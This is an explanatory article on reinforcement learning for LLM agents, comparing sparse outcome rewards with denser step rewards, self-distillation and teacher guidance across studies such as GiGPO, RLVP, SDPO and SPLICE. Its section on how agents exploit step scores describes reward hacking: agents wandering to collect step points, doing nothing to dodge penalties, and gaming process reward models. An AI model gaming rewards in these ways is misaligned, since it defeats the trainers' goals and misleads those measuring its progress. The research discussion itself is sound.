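Outcome rewards can rise without the agent learning to gather or use information. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which an agent must ask informative questions and use the answers well to find a solution. The paper calls the failure to develop these two skills information self-locking.

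One test task was MediQ, in which the agent questions a simulated patient and then chooses between possible answers to a medical question. Zou and colleagues counted the new clinical facts that each of the agent's questions revealed. In another task, the agent had to infer a user's preferences by asking the user to compare pairs of items. They counted a comparison as informative if each item was better than the other in at least one respect, because the user's choice then revealed which respect mattered more.

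When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with PPO on final rewards, the rewards rose, but the agent's questions became no more informative, and sometimes less so. Its use of the answers improved only slightly.

To find out why, they kept the questions and answers the same but had a fixed rule or a stronger model interpret them. The link between informative questions and reward then became much stronger. The questions had been useful, but the final score didn't reflect this because the agent used the answers poorly.

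An agent that often misuses the answers it gets can be much slower to learn which questions are good. Suppose a good question would raise the chance of success from 50% to 80% if the agent always used the answer correctly. By the earlier calculation, telling the good question from a useless one would take about 18 rollouts with each. If the agent uses the answer correctly only 10% of the time, the good question raises success to just 53%, and the comparison takes about 2,200 rollouts with each. Conversely, an agent that rarely asks good questions gets few useful answers to learn from.

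Zou and colleagues express this dependence as a pair of bounds. Let I stand for how informative the questions are and C for how well the agent uses the answers. When both are low, the improvements from one small update satisfy approximately

ΔI ≤ η · α · C

ΔC ≤ η · (β₁ · I + β₂ · C)

where η is the step size and α, β₁ and β₂ are positive constants that depend on the task. If I and C are both close to zero, neither can grow quickly, so the agent needs many updates to escape. The proof assumes that the agent's current skill limits how much it can absorb from an answer, so part of the trap is built into the assumptions. The experiment with fixed questions is therefore important independent evidence for the link in one direction.

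Another test on MediQ shows how rewards can rise even when an agent does not get better at questioning patients. Zou and colleagues replaced every patient answer with "Unknown", which lowered accuracy from 41.25% to 30.50% before training, but only from 61.00% to 55.50% after training. Training thus raised accuracy by almost 20 points with real answers and by 25 points without any. The agent had become much better at guessing from the initial description, and the patient's answers contributed less than before. It also stuck to its first judgment more often. The higher accuracy is still real progress for a developer who wants correct diagnoses.

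Their remedy, AREW, labels individual steps as helpful or unhelpful. A question is helpful if it reveals new information, and an update to the agent's stated beliefs is helpful if it raises confidence in the correct answer. AREW increases the advantages of helpful steps, reduces those of unhelpful ones by the same total amount, and leaves the final reward unchanged. In one version of the preference task, PPO alone scored 18.3. Labeling the questions raised the score to 32.0, and labeling the belief updates as well raised it to 80.3. Some of this gain comes from additional supervision, since labeling the belief updates requires the correct answer at every turn.

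The size of these gains is uncertain. When Zou and colleagues reversed 10% of the labels at random in the same task, the score fell to 40.0, but with 20% reversed it was 65.0. With half of them reversed, the labels carried no information, yet the score was 30.3, well above PPO alone. This irregular pattern suggests that results vary greatly between runs. Still, AREW improved on PPO in 27 of 28 comparisons across seven tasks and two models, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall benefit.

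A similar problem appeared in a customer service benchmark in which both the agent and a simulated user can make repairs. Under PPO, the agent increasingly told the user what to do and used its own tools less. This solved some tasks, but tasks that required the agent's own tools remained difficult. With labels for failed tool calls and for progress toward the solution, the agent kept using its tools, and its average reward after 70 training steps was 0.50, compared with 0.20 without the labels.

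## Experiments that compare final rewards with denser ones

The most direct way to test whether sparse rewards slow learning is to vary how often the reward arrives while keeping the model, tasks and training method the same. Wang and Ammanabrolu did this in TextWorld. Most other experiments also add information that the final score lacks, such as a list of subgoals or a stronger model's judgment, so more frequent rewards alone do not explain their gains.

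### Changing how often the reward arrives

TextWorld can give rewards for completing parts of a quest. Wang and Ammanabrolu used these to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under three reward schedules, with 3,000 episodes for each. They used PPO and RLOO, a policy-gradient method with the leave-one-out baseline described earlier. Before this training, the model succeeded in 29% of test games.

| Reward schedule | Steps per reward | Success with PPO | Success with RLOO |
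|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 10.2 | 41% | 35% |
| Medium | 2.9 | 29% | 55% |
| Dense | 1.2 | 58% | 55% |

The densest schedule beat the sparse one by 17 percentage points with PPO and by 20 with RLOO. The medium schedule helped RLOO as much as the densest one did, but left PPO no better than the untrained model. Wang and Ammanabrolu suggest that RLOO's unbiased gradient estimates make it less sensitive to density, and warn that badly designed intermediate rewards can mislead an agent. Chance may also have played a part. With 100 test games, the standard error of a difference between two success rates is about 7 points, so PPO's drop from 41% with the sparse schedule to 29% with the medium one is less than two standard errors. The gains from the densest schedule are between two and three standard errors, but this doesn't account for variation between training runs.

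These are success rates at the end of training. A higher rate after the same number of episodes means more improvement per rollout, but it doesn't show how many more episodes the sparse reward would have needed to catch up, or whether it would have. The paper's learning curves compare PPO with RLOO, not one reward schedule with another.

The training method mattered at least as much as the schedule. On another set of TextWorld quests, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started at 15% and reached 88% with PPO, 51% with RLOO and 18% with GRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter model, PPO and RLOO both came close to 100%, while GRPO reached 79%.

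Wang and Ammanabrolu also compared rewards on real programming tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 90 SWE-Gym tasks, then measured the average share of unit tests that the model's repairs passed on 25 other tasks.

| Reward during training | Tests passed afterwards |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 4.0% |
| 1 if the repair passes every test, otherwise 0 | 4.2% |
| Share of tests passed | 22% |
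| Tests written by the model CodeRM-8B | 7.2% |
| Tests written by GPT-4.1 | 9.3% |

Wang and Ammanabrolu call the share of tests passed a dense reward, but the tests run on the finished repair, so each rollout still gets one score, though a finer one than pass or fail. The obstacle was therefore probably the all-or-nothing threshold rather than the delay. A model that passes 4% of tests on average can pass a complete test suite at most 4% of the time. If the training tasks were as hard as the test tasks, at least 85% of groups of four rollouts, their default size for GRPO, would contain no complete success. In those groups, the share of tests passed can still give a partly working repair a higher score than a useless one.

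The comparison is somewhat biased toward the finer reward, because training with it directly optimized the quantity the evaluation measured. The evaluation also had only 25 tasks, so one complete repair is worth 4 points. The differences between the 0-or-1 reward and the two model-written test suites therefore amount to little more than one task.

### Step-level credit from the same final scores

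A trainer can also assign different credit to different turns without adding new rewards. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced GiGPO, the best-known such method for agents and the one SCPO builds on. GiGPO starts with an ordinary GRPO group of rollouts on one task, then looks for environment states that recur within or across rollouts. All the actions taken from one such state form a second, smaller group.

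Each action in this group gets a return, which is the final reward reduced by a discount factor γ for every turn that was still to come:

Rₜ = γ^(T−t) · R

Here t is the turn of the action, T is the last turn and R is the final reward. The action's step-level advantage is its return minus the average return in the small group. GiGPO can also divide this difference by the standard deviation. The trainer multiplies the step-level advantage by a weight and adds the result to the usual advantage for the whole rollout.

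Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with a search results page in WebShop. In one rollout, the agent clicks on the wrong item, returns to the results, clicks on the right item and buys it. In another, it clicks on "next page" from the same results and never finds the item. Suppose γ is 0.95 and, in the first rollout, the agent clicks on the wrong item on turn 2, clicks on the right one on turn 4 and buys it on turn 5. The returns are 0.95³ = 0.86 for the wrong item, 0.95 for the right item and 0 for "next page". Subtracting the average of 0.60 gives advantages of about +0.25, +0.35 and −0.60.

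GiGPO ranks the three actions correctly, but the wrong click still gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered from it. The wrong click ranks below the right one only because it came earlier, and without discounting (γ = 1) the two would tie. Separating them more clearly takes more rollouts, including some in which the agent buys the wrong item.

GiGPO provides a local baseline, which GRPO lacks after the first turn. It collects no additional rollouts, and the grouping adds less than 0.002% to training time. It depends on repeated states, many of which Feng and colleagues attribute to loops and ineffective actions. If a state occurs only once, its group has one member and the step-level advantage is zero. A coding agent whose edits differ in every rollout would therefore probably benefit less.

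In their experiments, GiGPO beat GRPO by more than 12 points on ALFWorld and more than 9 on WebShop. Later papers disagree about the size of this gain. Yang and colleagues and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, list identical success rates for GiGPO but different ones for GRPO:

| Model and benchmark | GiGPO | GRPO, according to Yang and colleagues | GRPO, according to *TRCA* |
|---|---|---|---|
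| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ALFWorld | 86.7% | 72.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 90.8% | 77.6% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, WebShop | 65.0% | 56.8% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 72.8% | 66.1% | 75.0% |

GiGPO leads on ALFWorld by at least 7.5 points in both papers. On WebShop, it leads in one paper and trails in the other. The two GRPO results for the smaller model on WebShop differ by almost 15 points, which is more than any gain from step-level credit in the table. A weak GRPO baseline can therefore make final rewards look less efficient than they are.

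### A signal when every rollout fails

If every rollout in a group fails, all the returns in GiGPO are zero, so its step-level comparisons provide no learning signal either. This is common at the start of training. In a sample of long tasks, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that 96.5% of rollouts by the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed, and that 85.6% of groups contained no successful rollouts.

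Yang and colleagues' method, CovGPO, compares failed rollouts by how much they explored. A rollout's coverage is the share of its turns that produced an observation new to that rollout. An agent that reads 30 new observations in 50 turns scores 0.6, while one that reads 10 and then repeats itself scores 0.2. When every rollout in a group fails, the trainer computes the advantages from these scores and multiplies them by 0.3. If at least one rollout earns a reward, the trainer uses the ordinary advantages instead.

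With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, adding coverage to GiGPO raised success from 86.7% to 92.2% on ALFWorld and from 65.0% to 72.4% on WebShop. The gains over GRPO were smaller, at 1.7 and 4.1 points. Coverage also sped up learning in one ALFWorld run, where GiGPO had reached 32.8% after 60 of 150 epochs and the version with coverage had reached 49.2%. As successes became more common, the use of coverage scores fell from 29.4% at epoch 10 to 4.7% at the end.

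Coverage encourages exploration, but it hardly measures how close a failed rollout came to success. To test this, Yang and colleagues let the agent continue both rollouts in 246 failed pairs for another 25 turns. The rollout with the higher coverage succeeded in 4.5% of pairs and the other in 3.3%, a difference of only three rollouts. Coverage scores are still better than arbitrary ones. When the researchers replaced them with random numbers, success fell to 83.6%, below GiGPO without any substitute score.

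The method is also sensitive to the weight on coverage. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered success on ALFWorld from 92.2% to 78.3%, although a weight of 0.7 gave 83.6%, so some of this variation is probably noise. An alternative is to keep sampling rollouts until a group contains different rewards. In the same comparison, this reached 84.9% on ALFWorld with final rewards alone, compared with 72.8% for GRPO, but it needed many more rollouts.

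*TRCA* uses a checklist of conditions that a language model writes for each type of task before training. Some conditions describe useful evidence, such as seeing the object that the task requires, while others describe completed operations or invalid commands. The agent gains or loses reward at each turn according to the conditions that the turn meets, and most of the weight goes to conditions met for the first time in the rollout. The trainer then compares actions from similar states, much as GiGPO does.

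The paper measures success against the number of rollouts, which directly tests sample efficiency. On ALFWorld tasks with two objects, the checklist method went from 11.5% to 69.2% success with 3,840 rollouts, while GRPO reached 46.7% with 6,400. On cooling tasks, it reached 53.8% with 3,840 rollouts, slightly below GRPO's 57.7% with 6,400. These curves are based on few test tasks, as percentages such as 11.5, 34.6 and 69.2 correspond to 3, 9 and 18 successes out of 26. The checklist also gives the trainer the intermediate goals, so the gain reflects both denser rewards and additional knowledge of the task.

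Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, derive a condition that any such extra score has to meet. Suppose that the total reward is R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome, Φ is a score for the path the agent took and β is its weight. Within a group of rollouts, the variance of the reward is

Var(R) = Var(O) + β² · Var(Φ) + 2β · Cov(O, Φ)

If every rollout fails, the first and third terms are zero and only β² · Var(Φ) remains. The extra score then helps only if the current model produces rollouts with different values of Φ, so a reward for a subgoal it never reaches is as uninformative as the final reward.

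RLVP uses fixed rules to check each of an agent's actions. The agent receives a small credit for verified progress and a penalty for an action known to be bad, such as a destructive command. Li and Shi tested the credits on formal algebra proofs, which the agent builds one step at a time while the proof checker Lean reports the remaining goals. The agent earned a credit each time it reduced the number of goals. A 4-billion-parameter model needed an average of 4.4 training iterations to reach 90% success with these credits, and 7.0 with the final reward alone. Every run eventually reached 100%, except one with the final reward alone that became unstable.

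With a 30-billion-parameter model, the credits again reduced the number of iterations, from 8.5 to 5.4, but three of the five runs with final rewards diverged. A different optimizer prevented this but raised the average to 19.2 iterations. For this model, the choice of optimizer therefore affected the speed of final-reward training more than adding the credits did. Li and Shi also report that their first experiments, with one run per setting, showed dramatic speed-ups that disappeared when they used more random seeds.

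On software repair, the credits did not help because the natural measure of progress was the share of hidden tests that a repair passed, and every early rollout passed none. This is consistent with Wang and Ammanabrolu's success with the same kind of reward, since their untrained model already passed some tests. A trainer can check for this problem in advance by sampling a few rollouts and seeing whether their partial scores differ.

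On command-line tasks, the penalties reduced harmful actions from 3.7 to 0.7 per rollout, but success was about 10% with or without them. When Li and Shi trained models on penalties without an outcome reward, success fell to zero in every run, because a model can most reliably avoid penalties by doing nothing.

### How agents exploit step scores

Positive step rewards can also let an agent maximize its score without doing the task, just as penalties can when the agent stops acting to avoid them. Suppose that every sensible-looking turn in the apple task earned 0.1 points and success earned 1. The eight-turn solution would earn 1.8 points, while an agent that failed but kept opening and inspecting cupboards until the 50-turn limit would earn 5. A training method that was better at maximizing this reward would therefore produce an agent that finished the task less often.

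Yang and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they applied coverage scores to all groups instead of only failed ones. Adding the scores to GRPO in this way lowered success on ALFWorld from 72.8% to 68.3%. Once some rollouts in a group succeed, a short solution can have lower coverage than a long, aimless failure, so coverage conflicts with the final reward.

The risk is greater if another model assigns the scores. A process reward model is trained to judge intermediate steps, using labels that come either from people who mark individual steps or from repeated continuations used to estimate the chance of success after each step. Both kinds of labels are expensive, and the resulting model still makes mistakes. A policy gradient makes any highly scored action more likely, even if the score is wrong, so training gradually shifts the agent toward the actions to which the model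 mistakenly gives the highest scores.

According to Li and Shi, DeepSeek abandoned process reward models while developing its reasoning model R1, and described them as "inevitably" hackable. They also cite research in which summing a process reward model's step scores often caused training to collapse. These failures explain much of the appeal of final rewards. A model can also exploit a test suite or an exact-match check, but it has far more opportunities to exploit a judge that scores every step of a long rollout.

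One protection is to reward changes in a measure of progress instead of its level. If Φ is the progress so far, each turn earns the new value of Φ minus the old one. Picking up an apple and putting it down again then earns nothing overall. If Φ also returns to zero when the rollout ends, the bonuses in a rollout add up to

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (0 − Φ_last) = −Φ₀

This total depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every rollout of the task and cannot change which rollout is best. Researchers call this potential-based shaping, and Li and Shi point out that it can be safe without being useful. Two failed rollouts have the same total however far each got, so a method that compares whole rollouts still learns nothing from a group in which every rollout failed. To learn from such a group, the trainer has to let failed rollouts keep credit for partial progress, as RLVP and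 *TRCA* do, and that credit can distort what the agent learns.

Work since R1 has tried to limit this distortion without going back to final rewards alone. RLVP uses rules that a program can check, so there is no learned judge to exploit. TRCA fixes its checklist before training and gives most of the credit only once per condition. Even fixed rules can cause problems. Li and Shi found that rewarding tidy habits, such as reading a file before changing it, limited performance once the model had mastered the task, because training kept optimizing the habit. Rewarding progress toward the goal did not limit performance in this way.

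### Copying a solution that reinforcement learning has found

On-policy distillation is training in which a teacher model scores every token of the student's own rollouts. It is the densest scheme in common use, and Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article, compares it directly with reinforcement learning. The student writes a solution, and the teacher then reads it and computes how likely it would have been to choose each token itself. The advantage of a token is

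A = log π_teacher − log π_student

where the two probabilities are those that the models assign to the token the student wrote. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is +0.6.

These scores can separate a mistake from its consequences. In one example, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, overlooking that they would melt. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the wrong reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, because the earlier text made that answer predictable.

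Thinking Machines Lab first trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on DeepMath, a collection of math problems, using a LoRA adapter of rank 128. It then used the resulting model as the teacher for a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base with an adapter of the same size. The student matched the teacher's score on AIME, a math competition, in fewer than 10 update steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. The difference between the two models' token probabilities also fell almost to zero.

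The lab estimates that distillation took 7 to 10 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning and 50 to 100 times less computation. The gap in computation is larger because each distillation step also used less of it. Reinforcement learning needed rollouts nearly as long as those in the final test, since an unfinished solution has no correct answer to reward. Distillation can score an unfinished solution, so shorter rollouts were enough. It also worked with much smaller batches because the token scores are less noisy, which fits the lab's earlier argument about bits per episode.

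In another test, the student trained on a single math problem for 20 steps, with 256 rollouts per step, and roughly matched the teacher's AIME score. Reinforcement learning on one problem often leads a model to memorize the answer, but here the teacher scored every choice the student made, not only the result.

These results come from mathematics, where a rollout is a single piece of text and no environment responds to it. More importantly, the experiment shows only how quickly a model can learn a known solution from dense scores, because reinforcement learning had already discovered the solution. With the 70 steps that produced the teacher included, the distilled model took more training in total than the original.

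Fewer than 10 updates were enough to teach the model the solution, so the number of changes it needed does not explain why reinforcement learning took 70 steps. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation on search, which includes trying out strategies and working out which of them deserve credit. The experiment cannot show how much computation goes to each. A perfectly accurate score for each step of an attempt would remove the need to work out credit, but the model would still have to try a good strategy before any reward could reinforce it. A sevenfold to tenfold reduction in training steps is therefore an optimistic estimate of what denser rewards could achieve without a teacher that already knows the solution.

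The student and teacher were also unusually well matched, because they had started as the same model. In another experiment, where the teacher had not come from the student, the lab needed about 150 steps and 77,000 problems, with four rollouts per problem, to raise the student's AIME score from 60% to 70%. That is still little compute compared with reinforcement learning. The lab cites figures from Qwen3's developers, who used reinforcement learning to raise an 8-billion-parameter model from 55.0% to 67.6% on AIME in 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in about 1,800 GPU hours, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

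Dense scores can make a model worse even when they come from a stronger one. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) distilled a 7-billion-parameter model into a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already improved through reinforcement learning. The teacher had slightly higher test scores, but the student lost the gains from its earlier training. Distillation pulled the student toward the teacher's way of reasoning, which resembled the student's own before reinforcement learning.

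### Dense guidance for agents

Training on known solutions first can also reduce the number of rollouts an agent needs. In TextWorld, the game engine supplies a correct solution for every quest. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 60 solutions and then used PPO for 400 episodes, after which the model succeeded in 85% of test games. With PPO alone, it succeeded in 54% after 1,000 episodes and 88% after 5,000. On longer quests that neither model had trained on, the model that had seen solutions succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 12% for the model trained with PPO alone.

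Scoring an agent's own rollouts with a teacher is harder, since the teacher has to judge situations it would never have got into itself. Li and colleagues measured a similar effect in long math solutions. They cut off the student's solutions at different lengths and let the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens, the teacher's accuracy was 37 points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens the lead was 2 points. Training worked best with solutions of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens and became unstable with longer ones. Li and colleagues doubt that the method will extend cleanly to agents, whose rollouts are often far longer.

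In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026), Li, Zheng and colleagues observed this problem in agents. Small mistakes by the student added up over several turns, and the teacher's scores became least reliable where the student most needed help. They let the teacher take some turns early in training, then gradually handed all of them back to the student. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) instead starts the student from points in the teacher's recorded rollouts. If reinforcement learning produced the teacher, those rollouts already exist, so distillation needs no further interaction with the environment. Another drawback is that a student trained only to imitate its teacher is unlikely to surpass it. *ATOD* (2026) combines distillation with reinforcement learning to avoid this limit.

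The closest agent counterpart to the Thinking Machines experiment uses a stronger model only where final rewards provide no signal. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Every Rollout Fails*, call their method SPLICE. Groups with mixed results go through ordinary GRPO. If every rollout in a group fails, the method works as follows:

1. The stronger model reads one failed rollout and picks a point from which to resume it.
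2. It writes three short alternative segments from that point, each at most about 30% as long as an average rollout.
3. The current model continues from the end of each segment three times, and the usual final check scores the results.
4. The trainer discards segments that never led to success and trains the current model to imitate the others, with more weight on those that succeeded more often.

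In one case, the agent had to fix a division-by-zero error that occurred when a program saved an empty array. Its original repair handled the reported example but missed a related one. The current model then continued three times from the end of each of three new segments. It succeeded in none of the continuations after the first segment, one after the second and all three after the third. The trainer dropped the first segment and gave the second and third weights of 0.12 and 0.88. This method assigns step-level credit based on final scores, much like the restarts Jung and colleagues used to test whether a segment mattered.

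Hou and colleagues trained two models on 3,200 programming tasks and 3,200 research tasks. They tested the models on SWE-bench Verified and on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions that require repeated searches.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-8B, BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.5-9B, BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.2% | 16.4% | 53.2% | 42.5% |
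| GRPO with final rewards | 15.9% | 20.2% | 58.4% | 46.2% |
| Imitating the stronger model | 21.5% | 24.2% | 57.9% | 48.2% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 24.4% | 26.7% | 59.9% | 49.4% |
| SPLICE | 25.7% | 29.3% | 61.2% | 50.7% |

The benefit depended on the starting model. On SWE-bench Verified, SPLICE beat GRPO by almost 10 points with the weaker model but by less than 3 with the stronger one, which already solved more than half of the issues. This fits the theoretical result that outcome rewards work well once a model succeeds reasonably often.

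GRPO improved quickly at first and then leveled off, and SPLICE overtook it only later, so the learning curves do not show the early speed-up that distillation produced in mathematics. GRPO also finished in the least time. SPLICE's higher final success does not prove that it is more sample-efficient, because the experiment matched the training tasks but not the number of rollouts, and SPLICE uses up to nine extra continuations for each failed group.

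Training on final rewards also improved the weaker model's performance on tasks it could hardly ever solve at first. GRPO raised its success rate from 0.5% to 10.9% on 1,087 training tasks of medium difficulty, and from 0.2% to 6.4% on 1,771 hard ones. SPLICE reached 24.8% on the medium tasks and 15.4% on the hard ones. Some of GRPO's improvement probably carried over from other tasks.

Part of SPLICE's advantage came from the final check. Imitating a single segment without testing whether it led to success lowered the score on SWE-bench Verified from 25.7% to 21.2%. In a variant where the stronger model also wrote the continuations, training on the short segments alone gave 26.2%, but adding the complete continuations to the training lowered this to 22.3%.

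## Experiments that train on the text of rollouts

Most of the denser rewards in the last section added knowledge from outside the rollouts. Other experiments use text the rollouts already contain, such as error messages and the correct steps in failed attempts. If this text is useful, a model trained on it should learn more from the same number of rollouts. An improvement is stronger evidence of this when the method adds nothing else and the model still does better without the text in its prompt.

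### Rereading an attempt with feedback in view

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the same model as student and teacher. The student answers a question. The trainer then adds feedback on that answer to the prompt, and the same model computes how likely it would now be to write each token of its original answer. It doesn't write a new one. These revised probabilities become the training target, so the advantage of a token is

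A = log π(token | question, feedback, answer so far) − log π(token | question, answer so far)

This is the formula for distillation from a separate teacher, except that the teacher is the same model given more information. The method is called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO).

In one example, Qwen3-8B had to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It used range(1, n + 1), which includes n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." On the second reading, the probabilities changed mainly where the mistake was. Suppose the student had given "+" a probability of 0.8 at that point and the closing bracket 0.15, and the feedback changed these to 0.1 and 0.85. The advantages would be −2.1 for "+" and +1.7 for the bracket, and close to zero for most of the other tokens. The bracket gets an advantage even though the student didn't write it there, because SDPO compares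 the 100 most likely tokens at every position.

If another attempt at the same question succeeded, the teacher receives that solution as feedback. If every attempt failed, it receives the environment's output, such as a runtime error with the line number and the input that caused it. A successful attempt serves as its own reference solution. The trainer therefore still needs the final score to identify which attempts succeeded.

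Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest questions. GRPO raised accuracy from 27.9% to 41.2%, and SDPO raised it to 48.8%. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the rollouts. The model received no feedback during the evaluation, so the improvement was in its weights. SDPO doesn't require a second model, and computing the extra probabilities takes little time compared with generating the answers.

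The result is weaker evidence about performance on new problems. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that the same 131 questions were used for training and evaluation. The evaluation was stricter only because it ran all the tests, while training used half of them.

Hübotter and colleagues used separate test questions for four sciences and a tool-use task. These environments return only a score, so SDPO's extra information came entirely from successful attempts in the same group. After five hours of training, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6% across two models, but the gain was very uneven. On chemistry, Olmo3-7B-Instruct reached 80.0% with SDPO and at most 57.5% with GRPO, while GRPO scored higher on biology with both models. The comparison held training time constant, not the number of rollouts, and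 SDPO's answers were less than a third as long on average, so part of its advantage is in compute efficiency.

### Separating information from density

SDPO uses more information than GRPO and also gives each token its own credit. To separate these effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged the SDPO advantages over each answer, leaving one number per rollout, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but still clearly beat GRPO, so the text helped even without finer credit, and finer credit added to the gain.

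They also varied what the teacher saw:

| Feedback to the teacher | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy within 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Environment's output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Successful attempt from the group | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both kinds | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both kinds and the student's own attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Neither successful attempts nor error messages alone did much better as feedback than GRPO's final 41.2%, but the two together did, probably because they help in different groups of attempts. A successful attempt shows what the failed ones in its group should have done. On the hardest questions no attempt succeeds, so the teacher has only the error message to work from.

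The hardest questions also give the clearest test of whether error messages help. Hübotter and colleagues selected nine that the untrained Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, and trained on each one separately. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the untrained model and 35.6% for keeping the earlier feedback in one long conversation. Every reward before the first success is 0, so the scores could not have guided the search. SDPO's advantage over repeated sampling most likely came from the feedback, although nine questions are a small sample.

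The teacher could not solve most of the questions in this experiment either. Even when given feedback, its initial accuracy was below 1% on almost all the questions and zero on 78% of them. Its judgments about individual tokens were still good enough to move the student toward a solution.

SDPO depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback. Its advantage over GRPO was smaller with smaller models, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Many of the ALFWorld results described earlier came from models of that size, so SDPO might not have helped there. Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO only on single-response tasks and left long agent tasks to future work.

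### A teacher that has read the solution

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), which works much like SDPO but gives the teacher a reference solution from the dataset instead of feedback on the attempt. The student sees only the math problem and writes an answer. The same model, now also given the solution, scores every token of that answer.

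OPSD used one rollout of 1,024 tokens per problem and converged within 100 steps. GRPO used eight rollouts of up to about 16,000 tokens each. That is an eighth of the rollouts per problem and, if GRPO's answers reach their full length, less than a hundredth of the tokens. The table gives average accuracy on three math competitions:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO, best checkpoint | OPSD after 100 steps | OPSD, best checkpoint |
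|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

Only the smallest model shows a clear difference in accuracy. With the other two, OPSD leads only at its best checkpoint, and after 100 steps OPSD was slightly behind GRPO's best. GRPO also had little to learn from on this dataset, since most of its groups had zero variance.

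The efficiency figure does not account for the source of the solutions OPSD used, which a stronger model had written with full reasoning. GRPO used only the correct answers. The OPSD result therefore shows how quickly a model can absorb a known solution, as Thinking Machines Lab's distillation experiment did, but is little evidence of how much information the student's own rollouts contain. Access to the solutions was not enough by itself, since supervised training on them lowered the average score for all three models. Zhao and colleagues attribute this drop to the solutions' terse style.

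Kim and colleagues found that giving the teacher the answer can reduce the student's accuracy. When they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with SDPO on about 14,000 varied math problems, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%. GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. A teacher that is given the solution doesn't need to reconsider its reasoning, so it assigns low probabilities to words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". The student learns to omit these words too, although it isn't given the solution and may need to reconsider.

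On 100 problems of medium difficulty, the untrained model used about 183 such words per answer. With a full solution in its prompt, it used about 9, and its answers shrank from 13,054 tokens to 1,873. Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 short, correct answers written with the solution in the prompt, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped from 54.8% to 20.2%. When they instead used 800 correct answers written without the solution, accuracy dropped only to 51.0%.

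The short answers could have been harmful for other reasons, so Kim and colleagues also penalized words expressing doubt directly. During ordinary GRPO training, they gave every such word a negative advantage, even in correct answers. Accuracy fell again, though less than with SDPO. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar result, but it is much weaker evidence. After fine-tuning on answers without expressions of doubt, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 13.3% to 6.7% on AIME 2024 and Qwen3-8B-Base from 16.7% to 3.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, so these are drops from four correct answers to two and from five to one.

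The number of training problems helps explain why SDPO did so well in its own paper. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1 to 512 math problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores and gave much shorter answers. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. Even after training on the full dataset, the SDPO model scored lower than the untrained model on competition problems outside the training set. The SDPO paper's LiveCodeBench experiment had only 131 questions, and its chemistry dataset has just six types of problem. SDPO's fourfold saving in rollouts is therefore good evidence about learning a narrow set of tasks, but it may not hold for a broad one.

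It is less clear why Zhao and colleagues saw gains on competition math while Kim and colleagues saw losses. One possible reason is that Zhao and colleagues capped how much any one token could contribute to the loss. Without the cap, stylistic words contributed more to the loss than mathematical ones, and training collapsed. They also measured the difference between teacher and student in the opposite direction from the SDPO formula. When they tried SDPO's direction on Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 36.7% to 35.0% after 100 steps, compared with 41.1% using their own direction.

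### Lessons from a second model

Muhtar and colleagues test their diagnosis on agent tasks. Their method, Complementary RL, trains two models. The actor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, attempts the tasks. The extractor, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, reads each finished rollout together with its result and the lesson that guided it. It can then write a new lesson, revise the old one or do nothing. Every five steps, it also reviews all the lessons, merging duplicates and discarding those that are no longer useful.

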